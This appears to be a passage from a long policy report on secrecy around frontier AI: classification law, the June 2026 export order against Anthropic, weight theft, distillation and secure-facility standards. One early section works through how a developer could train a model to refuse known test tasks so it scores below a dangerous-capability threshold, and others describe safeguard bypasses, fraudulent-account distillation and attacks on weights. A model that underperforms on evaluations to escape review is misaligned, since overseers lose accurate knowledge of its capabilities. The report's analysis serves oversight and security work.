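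The government's other reasons for secrecy include a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of advice to the president, which is close to the privilege that Hammond said these agencies lack. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims. The government's strongest argument is for withholding the partners' names, which it says come from confidential customer lists. Publishing them could also tell attackers which companies hold a powerful model. But these reasons don't justify hiding how officials choose the partners.

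### Secret questions and public rules

A good reason to keep the test itself secret is that developers can train a model for a test they have seen. People usually worry that publishing a test will make scores too high, but on a test for dangerous skills, a developer may want a low score to avoid the government's review.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test has 200 tasks and that a model counts as covered if it completes at least half. A new model can complete 120 of them:

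120 ÷ 200 = 60%, so the model is covered.

The developer has seen 40 of those 120 tasks and trains the model to refuse them:

(120 − 40) ÷ 200 = 40%, so the model is not covered.

The model is about as dangerous as before, because an attacker can ask for help with a slightly different task. Hickok, who is otherwise very critical of the order, accepts that publishing the questions would also help foreign adversaries.

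Officials can avoid both problems by publishing only the procedure. A school can tell pupils what an exam will cover, who will mark it and how to appeal, and still keep the questions secret until the day. Chilson thinks there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Officials could publish who decides, how long a review takes, what partners must do to qualify and how a company can challenge a result, without revealing the benchmark's tasks. It is less clear whether they should publish the exact threshold, because a developer who knew it could aim just below it.

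In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. She proposes two changes. First, the Defense Department would appoint research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and suitable staff, to assess models, though government agencies would still make the final decision. Second, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

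Outside assessors could find mistakes using only information that cleared officials already see. They would be more independent of AI companies than of the government, though, because the Defense Department sponsors several of the centres and would choose the assessors. The public would still have to trust the results. The published criteria would help outsiders more, since a hospital network that failed to become a partner could see which requirement it had missed.

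Congress may force more disclosure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking her FRONTIER Act, a bill to put frontier AI under civilian oversight. The new version would expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by 1 December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and several incoming committee chairs have promised investigations, but Trump can veto a bill.

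### What secrecy costs

Good measurements of how much secrecy harms AI research would strengthen all three arguments, but few exist. One small measurement comes from the records dispute, in which Protect Democracy waited 84 days, from 7 August to 30 October, for a decision on 60 pages, all of which were withheld.

FOIA requests are commonly delayed across the government. Adam Marshall writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year. A simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. That department holds few military secrets, so the figure mostly reflects an overloaded system. Still, people who use FOIA to challenge secrecy may wait half a year for an answer about a model that its developer has since replaced.

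Clearances would cost laboratories working time. If a clearance took six months and a researcher stayed for three years, she would miss a sixth of her time on secret work:

6 months ÷ 36 months ≈ 17%

Both numbers are invented, and she could do open work while waiting for her clearance. The loss would be far larger for a foreign researcher who could not get a clearance at all. Thiergart's warning that laboratories cannot replace many of their foreign staff therefore matters more than how quickly clearances are processed, at least for a laboratory that depends on them.

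Over-classification, the habit of marking documents secret when releasing them would do little harm, is harder to measure because outsiders cannot read them. The seven-page framework may be an example, since the government called it unclassified in August and too dangerous to release in October.

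## Whether the law lets a government classify privately built AI

The government can classify the framework if a leak would do enough damage, because the government wrote it. A company's model is harder to classify. Suppose a company in California trains a frontier model with its investors' money. The company stores the weights on its own servers, no agency commissioned the work, and the training data contained no secrets. Several American laws could limit what the company does with the weights, but Congress and past presidents wrote them for other purposes, and none fully covers this case.

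### The classification order

Most American secrets are secret under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), published by the Information Security Oversight Office. President Obama signed it, and no later order appears to have replaced it. An official may classify information only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The official has authority to classify, as the president, the vice president, agency heads and certain delegated officials do.
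- The government owns the information, produced it, had somebody produce it, or controls it.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, cryptology, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
- The official finds that one could reasonably expect a leak to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The California case easily meets most of these conditions. The defence secretary has the authority, a frontier model is a technological matter, and since Mythos an official could readily describe the damage. But the government doesn't own or control the file and had no part in making it, so the file doesn't even count as "information" under the order, which defines the term as material that the government owns, controls or had produced. The order also bars officials from classifying anything to restrain competition,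 and requires them to leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

A contract could change whether the government can classify a privately built model. If the Pentagon pays a company to train a model, the company has produced it for the government, and if an agency buys the model file outright, the government owns it. A model trained on classified documents is a simpler case, because the executive order on classification extends classification to anything that restates classified information or generates it "in new form".

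The law is less clear when the government rents a model. A licence to run a copy, as at Los Alamos, gives the government control of that copy but not of the original. Officials can treat their copy as secret, but the company can keep selling the same model. The position is similar when a developer lends a model to the government for up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409. The government can classify its findings, but it would need a very broad reading of "control" to classify the company's product.

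Many large AI companies are now government contractors. Under the order, a contractor that creates something it believes needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The agency still has to apply the ordinary conditions for classification, so this clause probably doesn't reach work that a contractor did for itself, though an ambitious official might try to use it on any model a contractor builds.

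A president could sign a new order without the ownership condition, but Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect that Congress would have to pass a new law before agencies could classify AI research or license models. They cite the "major questions doctrine", under which courts look for clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance.

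### Information that is born secret

Ownership doesn't matter under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Ordinary information is open until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data about nuclear weapons is "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the doctrine applies even to somebody who works out a design alone from public sources. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper that way, and the government classified his work.

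The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who "is about to" break the law. In 1979, the government asked a court to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. Its writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. The government accepted that the science was publicly available but objected to "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

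A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article. A newspaper, the Press Connection, then printed a letter that revealed much of the same material, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher call it the only case in which a court has directly addressed born secrets, so the doctrine has remained in force for decades almost untested in court.

The government's argument about combining public facts could easily apply to AI, since people use models to connect facts from many sources. Suppose the California company's model can explain how to build a warhead. Zhang and Henderson think the legal position depends on whether the developer can withhold the explanation. While the company keeps the weights private, it can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only an answer that gets past the filter would be Restricted Data. If it publishes the weights, anybody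 can remove the filter, and the file itself may have been secret from the moment training put the information into it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the law might cover only the weights that hold the nuclear information. In practice, it would then cover the whole file, as it does for a model trained on secret documents.

On this reading, the file's legal status depends on how well a filter works, and Zhang and Henderson themselves call such safeguards "fairly porous". The reading also doesn't settle the status of a model that contains no bomb design but could work one out. A physicist who could design a bomb is not Restricted Data, though her drawings would be, and a court might treat a model and its answers the same way.

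The rule about intent could lead cautious lawyers to advise companies to say less about what their safety tests find. Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the Progressive case seemed to take the publisher's "reason to believe" for granted once he had decided the information was dangerous. They think a developer's public warnings could count against it in the same way, and cite Anthropic's statement in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to models with real chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

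The Act covers only nuclear information. An AI model's skill at finding software flaws, such as Mythos has, would not make the model's file Restricted Data, however great that skill. Neither would an ability to design a biological weapon.

### Patent secrecy

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can also apply to private work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the Act lets agencies impose secrecy orders on new patent applications with national security implications. The California company can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent. An applicant has to describe the invention, and a company that wants to keep its weights from rivals has no reason to describe them. The Act could matter if the company wanted to patent a new training method, but the company could usually keep the method a trade secret instead.

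### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, limits how officials can use their powers over privately built AI, mainly when a company or its researchers want to publish something.

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers use to train and run a model, but not the weights. They rely on a later case in the dispute over cryptography. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code, which people can read, of an encryption program he had written called Snuffle, but the government required an export licence. A federal court agreed with Bernstein that his code was speech. As Mark and Scher read the appeal, the higher court did not extend this to object code, which only machines read.

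Mark and Scher think model weights are more like object code. Engineers write training algorithms in a readable language and discuss them, but they don't discuss a trillion parameters individually. They concede that the Bernstein ruling isn't binding precedent. Two other appeals courts have since held that code can be both expressive and functional.

Their argument about algorithms is fairly strong, at least for academic work. Their argument about weights relies too much on whether people can read them. Nobody can read the numbers in a digital film either, yet a law against publishing the film would plainly restrict speech. A better reason to treat weights differently is that somebody can run them to break into a computer. Even then, the setting matters, because Mark and Scher say Snuffle earned protection through Bernstein's use of it to communicate with other researchers. A university team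 that publishes weights so that others can check its results could make the same claim. They also think the First Amendment probably protects text that people write with a model, and a ban on the weights would take away the means of producing that text.

Courts might therefore give published weights some protection. The California company has a weaker claim because it doesn't want to publish its weights, and an order to guard them better would not stop anyone from speaking.

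A government would have much more trouble classifying know-how. A law forbidding researchers to publish a training method would be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens, and courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let the New York Times go on publishing the Pentagon Papers, a Defense Department study, because the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The fact that the study was classified was not enough to justify a ban.

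Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The government has had better evidence since Mythos, but it concerns what a finished model can do. A paper about training is several steps removed from a finished model, so it is hard to call the danger immediate. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who worried most about methods. The Constitution probably protects the methods from classification more than it protects the weights, and even people who would leave the science open want to guard the weights.

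The government could defend a licence for releasing models more easily than a ban on publishing research. Mark and Scher explain that when a licence affects speech, courts generally require clear standards, a prompt decision and a right of appeal to a judge, and the government has to justify a refusal. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in subjects such as conflict resolution, which suggests that it will accept some limits on speech for national security. The White House's unpublished framework would probably fail the requirement for clear standards if it became compulsory, since most developers have never seen it.

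### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Export law is the only legal route the government has openly used against a frontier model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was dated 12 June and arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a certain export. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account.

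The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff, but export rules treat permanent residents like citizens. Under those rules, a French engineer with a green card could legally have kept her access to the models, but a French colleague on a temporary visa could not.

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers and left its other models running. It said that day that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards without finding a general way to defeat them. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded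 in technical facts". It warned that holding every developer to the same standard would essentially stop new releases, because probably nobody can yet build safeguards that can't be bypassed.

Officials gave a different account. The administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reports. The evaluation does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell who was right. Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

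On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under control. Although Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed, it was probably allowed first because it had a short list of known customers, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

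### Why remote access was a new kind of export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

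Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation about military intelligence names particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for a licence requirement that broad. The 2018 act requires a public notice process, and four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

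Lawyers disagreed most about whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the weights stay on a server. Commerce had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks that power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes propose a law to settle doubt about whether a power already exists.

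The rules on foreigners inside the United States raise the same difficulty. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Commerce's rules also exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. That exclusion weakens the argument that access to a model is a release because users can copy its abilities through distillation. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it is a poor reason to treat every question as an export.

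Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answer might also count as controlled technology if somebody needs it to build a controlled product. This theory would be more convincing for an answer containing working attack code than for most other answers. It also doesn't match Lutnick's letter, which named the two models rather than any answers.

The government has a much stronger case for controlling the California company's weights file, because if the company sends the file to London, or lets a foreign engineer in San Francisco copy it, the recipient gets the technology itself. But Commerce has no standing rule for weights. The Biden administration wrote one in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Until Commerce issues a replacement, it would probably have to write to companies one at a time, as it did with Anthropic. The rules also exempt software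 that is already widely available, so they might not cover a company that had published its weights.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington, DC. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its product, and that the order went beyond the export statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, so Commerce could issue a similar one.

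Asked in July what would make the next company submit a model voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing but, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, does not mention export controls. A company can decline the government's review, but a letter like Anthropic's may follow.

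### What each law reaches

| Law | What the government could do about the company's weights file | What it could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Classify the file if the company made it for the government or sold it to the government | A file that the company paid for and kept |
| Atomic Energy Act | Treat the file as secret if people can extract nuclear weapons information from it | Skill at hacking or biology |
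| Invention Secrecy Act | Keep a patent application secret | Anything the company does not try to patent |
| Export law | Require a licence before foreigners get the file, and perhaps before they use the model | Americans without a clearance, and probably weights that are already public |

None of these laws clearly lets the government order the California company to put its file in a guarded room and admit only people with clearances. Officials can sometimes negotiate part of this. Anthropic agreed to security commitments before Commerce lifted the June order, though no statute clearly required them. A company that depends on foreign customers and engineers has little choice but to negotiate, whether or not the order would survive in court.

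Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes. Inspecting a model under these powers does not make it a state secret.

Congress could pass an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI. Mark and Scher consider that act a reasonable model for classifying research, though they warn that such a law might have to survive the test from the Pentagon Papers case. They also doubt that agencies could write rules fast enough to keep up with the technology. An agency that wants a secret frontier model sooner can pay a company to build one, but the company could still sell the public a similar model built with its own money.

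## How long secrecy keeps rivals behind

A secret model gives its owner an advantage only until somebody else has a similar one. A rival may steal the weights, learn the methods behind them, or hear that a result is possible and work out how to achieve it. A secure laboratory makes the weights much harder to steal but protects the methods less, and it cannot hide that a result is possible once a company has announced it.

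### The record of weight theft

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). RAND's earlier count of one or two leaked frontier models doesn't necessarily contradict this, because someone who received the weights legitimately can leak them by posting them online.

The closest case since then involves Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. The Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) states that the company at first told customers it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that on 9 November the company said the intruders had reached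 "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. "Secrets" here means passwords and digital keys. Investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In a second breach, on 24 October, intruders reached the company's development machines through a cloud supplier.

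The Taiwanese report interprets "incomplete models" as incomplete weights. If that reading is correct, this is a public case of outsiders gaining access to someone's weights, but none of the three accounts mentions a frontier laboratory's model. Notion, one of the affected customers, used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models, which anyone can download.

The dates matter more than the files. Fireworks took about a month, with help from a hired security firm, to establish that the intruders had reached models, and it was dealing with criminals rather than an intelligence agency. As many of RAND's specialists said, top-level state attacks rarely become public. Suppose that one state theft in ten does, and that each case is independent. The chance of seeing no public case at all is then

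0.9^3 ≈ 73% after three thefts

0.9^30 ≈ 4% after thirty thefts

The one-in-ten figure is invented, but with any similar figure, the clean record is good evidence that there haven't been dozens of thefts and almost no evidence that there haven't been a few. It is also better evidence about criminals than about states, because a criminal who sells stolen weights has to tell buyers about them, while a state can secretly run a stolen model inside its own agencies. The company that was robbed may not know about the theft, or may not want its customers to know. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked trusted channels for sharing incident reports as the second-highest priority in AI security.

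Spies have had opportunities to steal AI technology. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how researchers from the security company Wiz broke into three services that host AI models, including Hugging Face. The researchers said they had reached "millions of confidential AI artifacts", among them models, datasets and code. They reported the flaws and the companies fixed them, but a spy who found them would have kept quiet about them.

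### Methods that fit in a conversation

Model weights are stored in a file that a company can track, which makes them easier to keep track of than the algorithmic insights behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of those insights. It extends RAND's work on weights, with help from 20 experts consulted through a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. Its definition of insights covers ways of preparing data and training a model, techniques that improve a model after its main training, and ways of running it more cheaply or getting better answers from it.

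The same training method may be in code on a laptop, a design document, a chat channel and several researchers' heads at once, so a spy can choose the easiest target or wait for a researcher to change jobs. Small insights are the hardest to guard, and they can be the most important. The workshop's participants said that the transformer, the design most current language models use, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

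The study lists 44 ways of obtaining insights, most of which RAND had already listed for weights. The six new ones include reading a screen over somebody's shoulder and getting a researcher to reveal a method in conversation. The experts worried most about human contact of this kind. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, wrong settings and former employees. A company's own AI coding assistant, if it can read the whole codebase, may also show a secret method to an employee who has no permission to see it.

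RAND's five levels of insight security are meant to stop the same five classes of attacker as its levels for model weights. Each level also includes the measures required at the matching level for weights.

| Insight level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Private test copies of models; software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Sensitive research goes only to the teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
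| 3 | Formal compartments with codewords and access lists; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring of unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Encryption between compartments; soundproof rooms; review of publications; strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | Nobody works in two of the most secret compartments; no remote work; cleared staff; living quarters on site |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels, and they agreed that dividing information into compartments is central. The higher levels were controversial because they would hinder research. At level 5, a researcher could not combine ideas from two of the most secret projects, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers often need to combine insights from different areas. The necessary buildings can also take years to plan and construct, while some insights give an advantage for only weeks, so a company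 that starts building now will mostly be protecting discoveries it makes later.

An insight loses its value when something better replaces it or when a rival finds it independently, and laboratory security cannot prevent either. Until then, a rival that steals the insight still needs chips and engineers to use it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a computing cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, far less than leading American models cost. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

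### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a rival imitate a model without obtaining its weights or learning the methods used to build it. The rival sends the model a large number of questions, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to answer in the same way. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The rival learns only from the answers it collects, but it needs no more access than a customer has.

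Outsiders can gain access to an unreleased model without obtaining its weights. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an xAI employee accidentally published a digital key to at least 60 private models, some of which appeared to have been trained on data from Elon Musk's other companies. A security firm warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. During those two months, anyone who found it could have queried the models, though the weights stayed on xAI's machines.

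In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. On average that is

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 667 exchanges per account.

A busy programmer might get through that many in a few weeks, so an average account need not have looked suspicious. The haul would also have been small. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, at about four bytes a token, then

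16,000,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 64 gigabytes,

or about a sixteenth of a one-terabyte weights file. A limit on how fast data can leave the building, which might stop a thief from copying the weights, would not stop this, because the company was sending the answers out itself.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February. It said that Chinese companies used intermediary services to get round its access restrictions. According to OpenAI, these companies no longer just collected a model's written-out reasoning, but also generated artificial training data, cleaned it on a large scale and trained their models to prefer better answers.

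The US government followed with a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI on 8 September. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the advisory accused six Chinese companies of AI distillation, including Alibaba and the three Anthropic had named. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies dated the activity to "at least late 2024" and said it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

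China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless. It said that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, and that American developers had themselves disclosed using it on Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to AP. Global Times, a Chinese state-affiliated newspaper, objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory contained no evidence.

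Anthropic's figures are specific, but they come from its own records, which outsiders cannot check. The ministry has a good point about the technique, though its reply as reported does not address the fake accounts. Computer Weekly adds that the American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's data without permission. That affects how much sympathy they deserve, but not whether the copying took place. How much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying matters most for secrecy, and none of these sources gives a figure.

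To make distillation harder, a company can check customers' identities, look for suspicious patterns across accounts and show less of a model's reasoning. These measures all inconvenience honest customers, and a patient rival can get around some of them. The sure way to prevent distillation is to keep outsiders from using the model at all. Los Alamos received o3 in locked briefcases, but anyone who wanted to learn from the model's answers could use OpenAI's public product.

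### Knowing that it can be done

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The company kept the weights and training method private and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. But every competitor could see from the release that a model could do much better on hard problems if it worked through them at length first. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, along with its weights and a paper describing its training.

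Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of a reasoning model as an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. They contrast it with a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. Outsiders can also learn something about a model's design from public test results and the speed of its answers.

Proof that something works saves a rival from spending money on approaches that fail, and it helps the rival's researchers persuade their managers to fund the attempt. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, but competitors still learned from its announcement what such a model could do. A state that wanted to keep those capabilities secret too would have to hide the model's existence. A government project might manage that for a time, but it is much harder for a company that needs customers and investors.

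### What four months of secrecy buys

A common way to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones is to count the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score on a test and an open model first matching it. This gap is a rough guide to how far rivals are behind, because some rivals keep their best models private and some open models come from American companies. A developer may also have trained its model to do well on a popular test. And the gap leaves out the months in which a closed model exists but is not yet on sale, so it can understate a laboratory's lead.

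The four-month gap between o1-preview and R1 is a single case, and the gap may be longer or shorter for other skills, such as hacking. Four months is still a convenient figure for estimating what secrecy can achieve.

months gained = months until rivals get there independently − months until they would have stolen or copied it

Perfect secrecy about one model delays rivals by at most four months. If they would otherwise have had the model on its first day, the delay is 4 − 0 = 4 months. If stealing it would have taken them three months, the delay is 4 − 3 = 1 month.

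Against this stands the cost of slower research. Aschenbrenner thought a 10% slowdown worth accepting, and over a year it costs 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 months of progress. If rivals keep up their own pace, the slowdown uses up a gain of four months in

4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 years,

and a gain of one month in only ten months. A laboratory can avoid much of this cost by guarding the weights without restricting how its researchers talk to each other.

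His estimate that secret methods are worth 10 to 100 times the computing power shrinks too, because it assumed a lead of two to four years. RAND, like him, puts the gain from better methods at about threefold a year, so a lead of four months is worth only

3^(4/12) ≈ 1.4 times the computing power.

A four-month lead can still be valuable for some purposes. Software companies could use it to repair flaws that a new model has found, before attackers have a model as good, but it would be of little use to a weapons designer who needs a secret to last for decades.

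### Why four months may be too low an estimate

Rivals may be only four months behind because they copy. If they would be twelve months behind without copying, preventing it would add eight months to the lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes roughly this view. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said in September. According to Global Times, the American advisory also claims that distillation lets Chinese developers keep narrowing the gap.

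China's Foreign Ministry credits self-reliance instead. RAND attributes part of DeepSeek's success to new methods, including distillation from reasoning models, which is consistent with both explanations. Even if Bessent is right, his point supports restricting who may use a model much more than it supports securing the weights. Those restrictions could cost a company that depends on selling access more than securing the weights would.

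Aschenbrenner would answer that a few months could become decisive once AI does much of the research on AI. RAND's growth rates allow a rough check. Besides the threefold yearly gain from better methods, the computing power that developers use for training grows about fivefold a year. In four months a leader therefore gains

3^(1/3) × 5^(1/3) ≈ 1.4 × 1.7 ≈ 2.5 times in effective computing power.

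Suppose AI makes research on methods three times as fast. The leader then gets a year's worth of better methods in four months:

3 × 1.7 ≈ 5.1 times.

The lead roughly doubles rather than triples, because faster research on methods does not by itself supply more chips. When the rival reaches the same ability four months later, its research speeds up as well, so the delay stays at four months unless the leader's research has accelerated further in the meantime. Aschenbrenner has this further acceleration in mind, and if he is right, the four-month calculation badly understates the value of secrecy.

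Release dates could help show how much rivals depend on copying. Researchers could compare how long rivals take to match models that anyone can use with how long they take to match models like Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. Similar times would suggest that copying probably contributes little, while much longer times for the restricted models would support Bessent's view. The comparison would have to cover several models of each kind, since companies tend to restrict their most capable models, which may be harder to match for that reason alone.

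The effect of AI on the speed of research is harder to measure from outside. Somebody has to compare how fast a laboratory's researchers make real improvements with and without AI, and repeat the comparison for each new model. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an independent assessment, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A single assessment cannot show whether the speed-up is still growing. That takes a series of assessments, ideally at several companies, and the companies would have to let the assessors in each time.

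## Whether buildings and hardware can keep the weights from a state

A guarded building cannot stop rivals from distilling a model that is on sale, and it does little about methods researchers carry in their heads. It is more likely to protect the weights, which are one very large file on machines the company can count. The most detailed public design for such a building is the SL5 draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026.

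The draft assumes an attacker with 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, access that a state has built up over decades, and techniques years ahead of anything public. A company can't list all of this attacker's methods and block them one by one, so it has to build several layers of defense, in the hope that guards or software will notice an attacker who gets past one of them. It also needs a few physical limits that hold even if nobody notices the attack.

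### From the fence to the racks

Most of the draft's physical rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which has set the requirements for American sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) since 2010. The outermost layer consists of a fence, controlled entrances to the building, and controlled areas around the most sensitive rooms. These won't stop a professional intruder for long, but they give guards time to react.

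The next layer is the edge of the "Red Zone", which has to contain every machine with a network path to protected information. Ordinary offices can be in the same building if no network connects them to the Red Zone. People enter through a vestibule whose second door opens only after the first has closed. Sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind an employee. Staff also have to prove their identity in more than one way, which makes a stolen badge much less useful.

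The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and those must stay shut and be shielded against radio and optical spying. Pipes, ducts and power cables must pass through the shell without leaving gaps. The shell also has to muffle speech to "Sound Group 3 or 4", ratings at which someone outside may hear a raised voice but can't make out the words. Soundproofing protects conversations about methods much more than it protects weights, because a trillion numbers are too many to read aloud. A company that fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys may therefore need fewer of the ICD 705 rules than one that also fears sabotage or the theft of methods.

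Alarms cover every entrance, and motion detectors cover the space inside. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if the secret material is locked in approved containers, and within 5 minutes if it is in the open. Weights on running machines probably count as in the open, so the shorter limit should apply. Five minutes is still long enough to pull out a drive, so the alarm protects the weights only if the drive is encrypted.

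Once the weights are encrypted, the problem becomes keeping the keys secret. A common type of key is 256 bits long, roughly 30 billion times smaller than a one-terabyte file, so even a faint signal could carry it, which makes the TEMPEST measures important. Computers give off radio waves and draw varying amounts of power as they work, and both can reveal something about the data. The draft requires radio shielding around the Red Zone, dedicated equipment to condition the power supply, and wired connections throughout. The racks that run protected models get their own shielded enclosures, built to an NSA specification.

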